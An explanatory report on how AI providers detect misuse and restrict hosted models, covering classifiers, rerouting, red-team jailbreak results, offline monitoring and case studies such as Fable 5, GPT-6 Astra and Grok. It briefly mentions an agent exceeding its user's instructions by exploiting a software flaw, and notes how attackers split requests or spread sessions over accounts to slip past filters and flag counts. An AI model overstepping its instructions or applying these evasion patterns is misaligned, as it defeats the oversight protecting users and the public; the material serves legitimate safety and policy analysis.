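# How AI providers restrict or withdraw access after misuse

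## How a provider can change or withdraw access to a hosted model

Most people use a large AI model without having a copy of it. They type into an app, or their software sends text to a company's servers through an API (application programming interface, the channel one program uses to send requests to another), and an answer comes back. The company that runs the model and sells or gives this access, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, is the provider. A model that runs on servers the provider controls is a hosted model. Much of its traffic comes through downstream developers, companies that build products for their own end users on a provider's model.

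A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, so the provider can change the service long after release. It can block one customer, lower a usage limit, switch off a feature or withdraw the model entirely. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) introduced the term "deployment correction" for any restriction a provider places on a model already in use.

### The path of a request

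A request passes through several stages before the user receives an answer, and the provider can intervene at each one. The order given here is simplified, because providers differ and some checks run at the same time.

The provider first checks which account a request comes from, using the login or key sent with it. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, the server returns error 401 if the key is malformed, revoked or expired, and error 403 if the key works but lacks permission for the requested resource. A provider can therefore shut a customer out by revoking the key, or block access to one resource by changing the key's permissions.

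A provider can also set a quota, the amount of use it allows an account in a given time. A quota over a short period is called a rate limit. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes these limits as a way to mitigate misuse and manage capacity. For the company's Claude Fable 5.2 model, they range from 4,000 requests a minute in the lowest standard tier to 13,000 in the highest, with further limits on the volume of text in and out. A customer who exceeds any of them gets an error until capacity frees up.

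The request then goes through an input filter, usually a classifier, which is a model or program that scores text or activity for signs of a given kind of misuse. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a version for suspect users in which the answer doesn't start to appear until the check has passed. If a request fails a check, the provider can reroute it to another model instead of refusing it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a request to Claude Fable 5 trips a classifier, the user gets a notice and the request goes to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Classifiers also flag some legitimate activity by mistake (false positives).

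The provider of a hosted model decides which version answers, how much text it can take in at once and which tools it can use. Providers also train their models to decline some requests, but some users look for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. An output filter scores the model's answers and can block a harmful one even when the question looked innocent.

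Finally, logs of requests and answers let a provider monitor offline, which means analyzing traffic after the answers have gone out. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared four companies' documentation as of May 2026 and found that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, while Google's standard tier keeps them for 90. Some customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. The provider will largely miss misuse by these customers unless it catches it as it happens.

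Account identification, rate limits and output filters were in production at all four companies in Ansari's survey (the fourth was Amazon Web Services). That rating means only that the controls exist, and Ansari rates their ability to withstand a determined adversary much lower.

### Why the provider must keep the weights

All of these controls sit between the user and the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If a developer publishes the weights (making the model "open weights"), anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware, where the developer can't close accounts or read logs.

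*Structured Access* (2022), a chapter by Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford, is the best-known statement of the idea that a developer can keep a model's file while letting others use the model. Shevlane notes that a trained model is both information, which people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool, which people can apply to a task. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane calls this kind of controlled interaction structured access, and it needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the system, or building a copy, to escape the use controls.

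An early example is GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API from 2020. OpenAI classed applications as generally safe, disallowed or to be judged case by case. A chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably have passed, but OpenAI wanted to keep developers from building an open-ended one.

Shevlane argues that developers of dual-use technology, meaning technology useful for both legitimate and harmful ends, cannot publish most of a model and withhold only the dangerous part. Users will either know too little to run the model or know enough to use it however they like. Researchers at Microsoft tried this kind of partial release with a chatbot called DialoGPT. Because they were worried about offensive output, they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could run the full system, while the rest could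 not generate any text with it.

Publishing a model's weights is also irrevocable. A developer who later learns that the model is more dangerous than it seemed cannot recall the copies or fix them remotely, and recipients can pass them to others. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that further training on a small dataset can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and that there is no effective way to send better safeguards to existing copies. O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their scheme because they consider the restrictions "largely unenforceable" there. This also matters for hosted models, because a user banned by one provider can switch to an open-weight model.

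A cloud company can cut off a customer who runs an open-weight model on its machines, but the model file still exists and can run elsewhere. Hosting a model protects its provider only while no one else has the weights. Thieves may take them, and a partner company may hold its own copy, which is why O'Brien and colleagues want contracts that bind partners to the developer's decisions.

One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in a few companies. Shevlane replies that open release gives each user freedom to use the technology but no say over how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. The reply is fair, but this would shift power to those bodies more than spread it. A provider that can withdraw a model can also be ordered to do so, as happened in June 2026.

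### Five kinds of correction

O'Brien and colleagues sort the available measures into five kinds.

A provider can block particular people or groups, or admit only users on an approved list. OpenAI asks downstream developers to attach a safety identifier, a code that stands for one end user, to each request. OpenAI says this lets it trace misuse to an individual. When it identifies a violation with high confidence, it blocks that identifier from its models, while the developer's other users keep their access. Trusted access schemes use approved lists to give verified users capabilities or looser safeguards that others do not get. Anthropic runs one for cybersecurity, where finding software flaws helps both defenders and attackers.

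**Limits on frequency** cap the number of prompts, calls to other software, end users or applications. As a standing precaution, Anthropic may start a new organisation in an "Evaluation" tier, below its standard limits, and it raises the allowance as the organisation builds up a history. A provider can also cut an existing quota, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists throttling among the possible responses to a suspected violation. A lower quota doesn't prevent any single harmful answer, so it is better suited to harms that need volume, such as mass-produced disinformation.

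A provider can restrict a model's capabilities or features by limiting how much text it takes in, stopping customers from retraining it, limiting how far it acts on its own, or filtering its output. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

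**Restrictions on use cases.** A provider can restrict the purposes for which customers use its model. Anthropic forbids predictive policing outright, and allows a customer to offer medical diagnoses only if a qualified person reviews each one before a patient relies on it. Such rules are hard to enforce by monitoring traffic alone, because the provider can seldom tell from a request how the customer will use the answer. O'Brien and colleagues say that a provider must know who its customers are to enforce bans on high-stakes applications.

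**Shutdown** ranges from taking a model off the market to destroying it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its language model Galactica after three days because it made things up.

The five categories overlap. A filter that blocks malware, for example, counts as a feature restriction but also forbids a use. The list seems better read as a set of tools a provider can combine, which is also how the paper presents it. A provider might let outside auditors retrain a model, for instance, but not offer that option to anyone else.

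### Why providers want more than one switch

Tay and Galactica were easy to withdraw because hardly anyone had built anything on them. O'Brien and colleagues expect this to change as businesses come to depend on a model. A shutdown would then break other companies' products and send customers to competitors, and in some industries people could die. A provider whose only tool is shutdown has strong reasons to wait until the evidence of danger is overwhelming. If it also has narrower tools, it can act early, as a precaution, with disruption it is willing to accept. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild measures such as filtering and a high one for shutdown.

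A provider that cannot restrict access selectively may have to withdraw it from everyone, as happened in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be cause for recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

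The drawback of measures that are easy for a provider to impose is that it can impose them on weak evidence. Legitimate users then face small refusals and delays, which attract far less notice than an outage.

### From detection to restoration

Corrections tend to follow the same cycle, whatever the tool: detect, decide, restrict, review, restore. O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar four-stage procedure, borrowed from cybersecurity. Detection can begin with a live classifier, offline monitoring, an outsider's report, or threat intelligence, which is information about particular hostile actors, their accounts and their habits that investigators gather and share among organisations.

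With Fable 5, the report came from Amazon. Unusually, a government made the decision, and the restriction followed the same day. In the review, Anthropic ran the reported tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws. The government lifted its controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, as Bove (2026) also reported in *Fortune*. The restored service was different because it had the new classifier in front of the model. Mythos 5 at first returned only to a set of approved US organisations.

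OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a largely rule-based process for withdrawing access to GPT-5. An organisation whose requests repeatedly score as high-risk gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI tells users who think a check is mistaken to contact its support staff, since feedback on a single answer does not lift account-level checks. OpenAI cannot currently unblock a safety identifier once it has been blocked.

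### What must exist beforehand

A provider needs identifiable accounts to restrict one user without affecting others. When OpenAI detects suspicious cybersecurity activity above its thresholds, it may suspend only the end user responsible if the downstream developer sends user identifiers. Otherwise, the developer's whole organisation may temporarily lose access.

A provider's contracts must allow it to restrict access. Anthropic's customers accept a policy that lets the company warn, throttle, limit, suspend or terminate them if it suspects a violation. Anthropic separately reserves the right to end a trusted-access programme or remove a customer from it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that ordinary service agreements often promise a minimum uptime, which gives the provider a reason to put a dangerous model back online unless the agreement makes an exception for emergencies. They also want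 safety-critical customers to arrange a fallback in advance, such as an older model or a human operator.

Logs provide the evidence for a decision to restrict access and for any later review of that decision. Anthropic required customers to accept 30 days' retention for Fable 5 so that it could study and counter jailbreaks, and acknowledged that the change "carries real costs for us with customers".

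Finally, somebody must have the authority to act. O'Brien and colleagues propose automating the responses that cannot wait for a person, such as filtering out a pathogen design before it reaches the user, and naming in a written plan who decides on the rest. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a model starts to misbehave between 1 and 2 a.m., and by 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that someone, or something, has hacked the system. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader consults the plan, finds that it permits an emergency shutdown without further approval, and turns the model off.

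## Filters, rerouting and feature limits applied as requests arrive

A live safeguard acts while the model is still processing a request. If a classifier's score passes a threshold, the provider's software responds, for example by refusing to answer. The provider can move the threshold, change the response or switch off a feature without retraining the model. Software makes nearly all of these decisions because they have to be made in seconds, whereas a ban can wait for an investigation.

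The classifier may score the request, the whole conversation, or the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several classifiers at once, each a Claude model prompted or trained to detect one type of violation. Anthropic's current checks also cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

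### Where to set the threshold

Anthropic has published the categories it uses for cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual-use work, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). It expects to allow many low-risk dual-use requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but still blocks a large fraction of them. Benign tasks, such as debugging, should get through, and any block is probably a false positive.

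Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this band of requests the "safety margin". It can widen or narrow the margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through. Anthropic argues that it also makes jailbreaks less dangerous, because many of them shift the classifier's boundary only slightly, so a user who gets past it may get answers only to requests in the margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous.

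No filter threshold can reliably separate authorized penetration testing from an attack, because a hired tester and an intruder can send the same request. They differ in who they are and whether they have permission, and the text alone rarely shows either.

Moving a threshold trades one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, the provider has to improve the classifier, as Anthropic tried to do for biology in the summer of 2026. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, reasoning that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. It then revised the classifier's written rules with advice from outside experts, used the new rules to produce training data, and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that biology requests went to a weaker model about 85% less often in the company's tests. It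 also says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research but gives no rate for misses, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from more accurate classification and how much from a looser boundary.

### Why providers filter in two stages

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious, and its filter catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. The filter would produce 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

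Suppose the provider then runs the flagged conversations through a second check that keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. This leaves 81 malicious conversations and 100 innocent ones, so about 45% of the remaining flags are correct. The second check can be slow and expensive because it reads only about 10,090 conversations. But the provider now misses 19 malicious conversations a day instead of 10.

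The provider could lower the first filter's threshold to catch some of the missed malicious conversations. If that filter then caught 99% of malicious conversations but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, the second check would leave 89 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. That is eight more true alarms and about 900 more false ones than with the higher threshold.

All of this assumes that the two checks err independently. If both react to the same words, an innocent conversation that sets off the first will probably set off the second, and far more than 100 false alarms will remain. A disguised request that gets past one check may also get past the other. OpenAI tries to limit this overlap in biology by training the model's own refusals separately from its classifiers, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

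OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage filter for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. A fast classifier, set to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content, passed the text it picked out to a slower model, which reasoned about whether the content was harmful or high-risk. On a deliberately hard test, the second stage caught 77.8% of the user prompts it should have flagged, and 37.1% of its flags were correct. For GPT-5.3-Codex's answers, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%.

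Those tests used past jailbreaks and borderline cases, so they don't give the error rates for ordinary traffic. They do show that OpenAI accepted more false alarms in order to miss less. OpenAI acknowledged that the extra flags can delay the discovery of a real attacker.

### What happens after a flag

Refusal is the simplest response, but it leaves a legitimate user with nothing. A provider can instead steer the model towards a more cautious answer. If a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, for example, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's text.

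Providers can stop an answer midway if harm becomes apparent only as the model writes, but by then the user has already seen part of it. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns customers with zero data retention that an error can arrive in the middle of a streamed answer. For these customers, OpenAI uses blocks on individual requests in addition to its usual limits on access. Holding back the entire answer until a check finishes avoids the partial leak, but everyone whose request is checked has to wait.

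An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, needs different treatment because it may already have changed files or sent messages. A provider can pause the task and let the user inspect what the agent has done. Ending the task is safer if the activity is malicious, but it can leave legitimate work half finished.

Rerouting requests to a weaker model suits dual-use subjects, where much of the danger comes from what only the strongest models can do. But users may get worse results without realising it, unless the provider displays a notice.

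A provider can also disable one tool and leave the rest of the service running. Before Anthropic launched its computer use tool, which lets Claude operate a computer, the company's tests indicated that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. Anthropic therefore built in an option to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

Anthropic doesn't charge for most Fable requests that it blocks before the answer begins. It does charge when the block comes from its classifiers for biology, frontier AI development or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model), so a biologist whose request is blocked by mistake still pays for it. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that these classifiers have its lowest false-positive rates.

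### Rerouting from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for rating dangerous capabilities and deciding on safeguards. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model met that standard but could not rule it out. As a precaution, the company began sending some suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cyber tasks.

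The monitor checked prompts, answers and the model's calls to other software for harmful actions, such as stealing credentials, and for high-risk dual-use work, such as complex exploitation or large-scale scanning. OpenAI warned in *Cyber Safety* that its detection systems could also mistake other activity for cybersecurity work. It expected rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but gave no figure.

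Repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute every request from an account. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a developer's guide to the system (Vaughan, 2026), describes this escalation and points to dozens of false positives that users had reported on the Codex page of GitHub, a code-sharing site. These reports show that errors occurred, but not how common they were.

At first many users had little sign that anything had changed. The logs showed which model had answered, and an early test version of the Codex command-line tool displayed a notice. OpenAI promised notices in its other Codex products within days. In the post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a paying customer reports noticing on the afternoon of 12 February that Codex had become slower and felt different, then turning on detailed logging and finding that GPT-5.2 had answered. This is a single anecdote, and the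 customer was guessing at the cause, but it fits OpenAI's account that notices had not yet reached every product. Users can't contest a reroute they don't know about, so in this respect a silent reroute is worse than a refusal.

To regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex, users could verify their identity through OpenAI's trusted access scheme or, according to Vaughan, wait for the restriction to lift. They could report a mistaken reroute with a feedback command in Codex.

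OpenAI soon planned to replace account-level checks with request-level ones in most cases, explaining that joining the trusted access scheme "may not be a good fit for everyone". The broader problem was that account-level enforcement is, in OpenAI's words, "relatively coarse-grained". A developer who spends an afternoon testing the security of one program might lose the better model for all their other work, whereas a request-level check affects only the request that triggered it.

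But a provider that looks only at single requests will miss some attacks. OpenAI argues that serious cyber risk is easier to judge from whole operations than from separate actions, and that an attacker might split a campaign into small steps that each look low-risk. So it had good reason to keep some account history in the system when it moved the restriction to individual requests.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI may hold an answer for an extra check and, during the wait, offer a retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. The user chooses whether to switch, and OpenAI says the control will not switch models silently. An account with many recent risky requests may face the extra check on every request for a while, including requests unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. The usual penalty for such an account used to be a weaker model, but is now a delay.

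Tests of how hard the GPT-5.3-Codex monitor was to defeat had mixed results. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across many forbidden requests, and found six complete ones. In another 2,151 hours, testers looking for gaps in coverage found 132 cases that the monitor should have blocked. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, needed only about 10 hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which succeeded on 77.8% of the requests in a test set with up to 200 attempts per request.

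OpenAI's testers worked with earlier models and changing versions of the monitor, so their counts do not measure the final system. The counts still suggest that the live filter is not enough by itself. OpenAI justified releasing the model partly on the grounds that it could still detect someone who got past the filter and withdraw their access.

### The safeguards of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the model's refusals and the filters around it.

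OpenAI measured refusals by running a fixed set of jailbreak prompts on the models without their production filters. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that each model refused.

| Subject of the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
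| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |

The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI generated these prompts specifically to defeat earlier models. Sol's low scores are therefore weak evidence of how it handles normal traffic. However, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which suggests that Astra learned more than how to recognise familiar attacks. Still, about one cyber attack in twelve got past Astra's refusals, so the filters would have had to catch it.

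Those filters again have two stages, a topic classifier followed by a reasoning model that can block an answer. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers, which read patterns inside the model as it works rather than its text. If a pattern suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer for a separate check, then either resumes it or stops it permanently.

OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter refusal setting, which it can turn on for accounts it considers higher-risk. Under this setting, the model declines most of the dual-use cyber work it would normally do. This is like changing a classifier's threshold for one group of users, except that the model itself refuses the requests.

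Another monitor checks for actions the user did not authorise, such as deleting data or transferring sensitive files. It targets misbehaviour by the model more than misuse by the customer, but a false alarm still interrupts the customer's work. The monitor runs alongside the agent, checking its written reasoning and actions, so harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. Some API requests lack a lasting conversation identifier, and for these the system can raise an alert but cannot pause the task. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that this monitoring comes at "significant compute cost".

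OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, said that the extra checks could "slow, pause, or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity". They could also interrupt long-running agents or work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. If the monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. OpenAI expected "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch, though it gave no figure for how often legitimate tasks would be interrupted.

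SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra on biology requests with safeguards in place and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from about 1%. In OpenAI's own broader tests, Astra refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessors, so the increase may be concentrated in the subjects that OpenAI guards most closely.

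### How often Claude Fable models fall back

Anthropic calls its rerouting of flagged Fable requests "falling back." When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. At the time, the flagged requests concerned cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation.

Users' experiences varied widely around that average. Someone who used Fable 5 to draft contracts might never have seen a fallback, while a biologist would have seen them constantly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when independent testers counted refusals as wrong answers on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score dropped from 93.18% to 55.56%. On a test of longer tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 completed itself and 17.6% for tasks its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have differed in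 difficulty, so the gap does not isolate the effect of switching models.

Anthropic's original policy was to limit Fable's effectiveness on requests related to developing frontier AI models without telling the user. After an outcry, it apologised and replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback, according to a *Wired* report relayed by Willison, a software developer and blogger. The company told the magazine, "We made the wrong tradeoff". The restriction remained, but researchers could now see when it affected their requests.

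Fallbacks have since become less frequent, at least in some subjects. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, the same figure as for the August update. Some users could also expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic said that Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. The launch figure of under 5% predates these changes and shouldn't be read as the current rate.

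Under the current rules for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, flagged requests about biology or frontier AI development go to Opus 5, and those about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. Neither Opus model answers attempts to extract a Fable model's reasoning. Users of Anthropic's apps see a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation stays on the Opus model until they switch back, which may trigger the same classifier again if the flagged message is still there. Users who don't want an answer from a weaker model can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request will then pause the conversation. API customers have to set up fallbacks themselves.

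The weaker models also have filters. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 sends flagged dual-use biology requests to Opus 5, and both models may send offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 also blocks the request, the user has to edit it and try again.

### Grok's image limits

In January 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, restricted a feature of its chatbot, Grok, after widespread misuse. Users of the social network X had been asking Grok to alter photographs of real women and children to show them in revealing clothing or sexual poses. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that researchers had found the tool producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour.

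The first restriction came on 9 January, when Grok began replying to image requests on X with a message that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. Subscribers could still make the same requests as before. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, an American television station, the limit seemed to apply only when a user tagged Grok in a public post. Anyone could still use the "edit image" button on X, and Grok's separate website and app still generated images for free.

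Several governments kept up the pressure by demanding internal data, introducing new rules or threatening to suspend X and Grok, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. On 14 January the company announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis". Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the change covered all users on X, including premium subscribers. Creating and editing images through the Grok account on X remained limited to paying users, according to TechSpot.

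The second restriction was much better aimed because it targeted the abusive edits whether or not the user paid, but it started badly. On 15 January, the day after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) noted multiple reports suggesting that people could still use Grok on X to undress people in existing photographs. These reports are too early to show how well the block worked later.

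## Monitoring stored traffic for misuse spread over many sessions

Offline monitoring works on stored traffic, so it comes too late to block the first harmful answer. But it can compare a conversation with the same customer's earlier work or with conversations on other accounts, while a live filter has access to little beyond the current conversation. A person can also read the most worrying cases before the provider restricts anyone.

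A provider can detect misuse spread over many sessions only if someone stores what its customers type. In June 2026 Anthropic made this storage a condition of using its most capable models, and companies in regulated industries objected. By September both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced systems for searching stored conversations without showing them to their own staff.

### Misuse that no single conversation reveals

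Someone planning an attack may spread requests for help over several conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*). A student or a system administrator might ask either question, so neither is worth blocking by itself. To catch this user, a provider has to review the two conversations together.

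Stored traffic also makes repeated attempts easier to detect. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker submits the same request in hundreds of slightly different wordings until one succeeds. The safeguards fail to recognise the wording that succeeds, but the hundreds of near-copies around it are much easier to notice.

Stolen credentials are a different problem because the account belongs to a legitimate customer. A thief with a company's API key sends requests under that company's name, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that each request can look ordinary on its own. The provider has to look for a change in behaviour, such as sudden requests on new subjects or a jump in volume, and it can only recognise one if it has a record of the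 account's normal use. Because the account holder is a victim, the provider should replace the key rather than ban the customer.

Larger operations may run through many sessions and several agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes one from Anthropic's September threat intelligence report. The operation targeted roughly 50 organisations, and in it an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. This kind of monitoring can also detect an agent that exceeds its user's instructions, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database, even though the user intended no harm.

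### From storage to a sanction

A provider can link only the sessions it still holds, so the storage period limits how far back it can trace a campaign. Providers often keep flagged material longer than the rest. Anthropic normally deletes stored conversations with its most capable models after 30 days, but according to its *API and data retention*, it may keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years.

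There are far too many stored sessions for people to read, so software then processes them. A classifier can score each session, or a language model can summarise each one and then analyse all of an account's summaries together. Summaries make long histories easier to compare, but any detail left out of the first summary will be missing from every later step. Because nobody is waiting for an answer, the provider can use a slower, more thorough model than it uses in a live filter. It can also run a new classifier over old traffic to find misuse it couldn't recognise at the time.

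Next, the software links sessions to accounts, and links accounts to one another if, for example, they share payment details or send nearly identical prompts. These links can mislead, because colleagues in one office may share a network and a set of standard prompts without being part of any scheme.

A person usually reviews the flagged cases, since a reviewer can often tell a training exercise from a real intrusion when a score doesn't distinguish them. Reading customers' conversations is intrusive, and providers limit who may do it. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* allowed a small set of approved reviewers to read flagged conversations, using software that prevented them from exporting, copying or downloading the text. A log that reviewers could not alter recorded each time they read one.

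If the reviewer confirms the misuse, the case goes to the staff who decide on a warning, a suspension or a ban. It may also go to investigators who study particular hostile groups. Anthropic said in 2025 that its enforcement and threat intelligence staff work in the same Safeguards team.

### Counting flags on an account

The value of looking at whole accounts is easiest to see with numbers. The figures below are illustrative and describe no real provider.

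Suppose a provider has a million accounts, and 100 of them belong to misusers. It examines 30 sessions from each account. Its classifier flags 0.1% of ordinary users' sessions and 20% of misusers' sessions. (Most of what a misuser does is harmless or looks it.) If each session is independent of the others and has probability *p* of a flag, the chance that an account collects three or more flags is:

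1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰ − 30*p*(1 − *p*)²⁹ − 435*p*²(1 − *p*)²⁸

The three subtracted terms are the chances of exactly zero, one and two flags. The result is about 0.956 for a misuser and about four in a million for an ordinary user. The table shows the effect of reviewing accounts after one, two or three flags.

| Flags that trigger a review | Misusers picked out, of 100 | Ordinary users picked out, of 999,900 |
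|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | about 29,600 |
| 2 | 99 | about 430 |
| 3 | 96 | 4 |

If a single flag triggered a review, reviewers would have to read through nearly 30,000 innocent accounts to find the 100 misusers. If the provider waits for three flags, it misses four misusers, but almost all of the about 100 accounts it reviews belong to misusers.

Real monitoring will do much worse than this, because the calculation assumes that false flags are independent of one another. Legitimate work that triggers the classifier once is likely to trigger it again, so a security researcher who studies malware will be flagged week after week.

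Suppose that 1,000 of the ordinary users are researchers like this, and that the classifier flags 10% of their sessions. The average flag rate among ordinary users would rise only from 0.10% to 0.11%, so a provider that checked only the average would notice almost nothing. But about 589 of the 1,000 researchers would reach three flags. The review list would grow to roughly 690 accounts, of which 96, or 14%, would belong to misusers. Waiting for six flags instead would cut the number of researchers on the list to about 73, but it would also cut the number of misusers to 57, and most of the people on the list would still be innocent.

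Providers can therefore reasonably use the count to choose which accounts to review, but it is a poor basis for punishing users. Before punishing anyone, someone has to read the conversations or find out who the user is. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program uses the second method, loosening cybersecurity filters on the company's Opus and Sonnet models for approved professionals. Joining still requires data retention, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, and a customer with zero data retention has to set up a separate workspace where storage is on.

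Misusers don't behave as the calculation assumes either. If one of them spread the same 30 sessions evenly over ten accounts, each account would have less than a 1% chance of reaching three flags, so a provider needs to link accounts before counting flags. The two conversations in Houze's example might produce no flags, so the software would have to compare the content of the conversations to catch that user.

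### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began storing all prompts and answers from its "Mythos-class" models for 30 days. The class covers the Mythos and Fable models, which share an underlying model, and Anthropic can extend the rule to later models of similar ability. People on consumer plans saw no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, which had to accept storage or do without the new models. They could turn storage on for one workspace and leave it off elsewhere. If they bought access through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the stored text stayed with the cloud company.

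Anthropic's reason was that some attacks become visible only when software can analyse many requests together. Its examples were state-sponsored espionage, data extortion and best-of-N jailbreaking.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because even under zero data retention agreements Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. In principle, it could already count a customer's flags over weeks or months without storing any of the conversations. The June rule added the text of unflagged sessions to what Anthropic keeps. Anthropic needs that text to connect requests that look harmless separately, to rescan old traffic with a better classifier, and to let a reviewer see what led up to an alert.

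The choice of 30 days is harder to assess. Anthropic says detection requires storage "for a meaningful period of time", but, as Help Net Security observes, it never argues that the period has to be 30 days. Keeping records longer does help. If the 100 illustrative misusers each have one session a day, a provider that keeps only a week of records and applies the three-flag rule at the end of each week would identify about 15 of them in any one week and about 47 over four weeks, compared with 96 if it could look back over 30 days. But this example again involves only flags, which a provider can keep without the text. Anthropic has published no comparable estimate of how much it gains by holding the text for 30 days instead of, say, ten.

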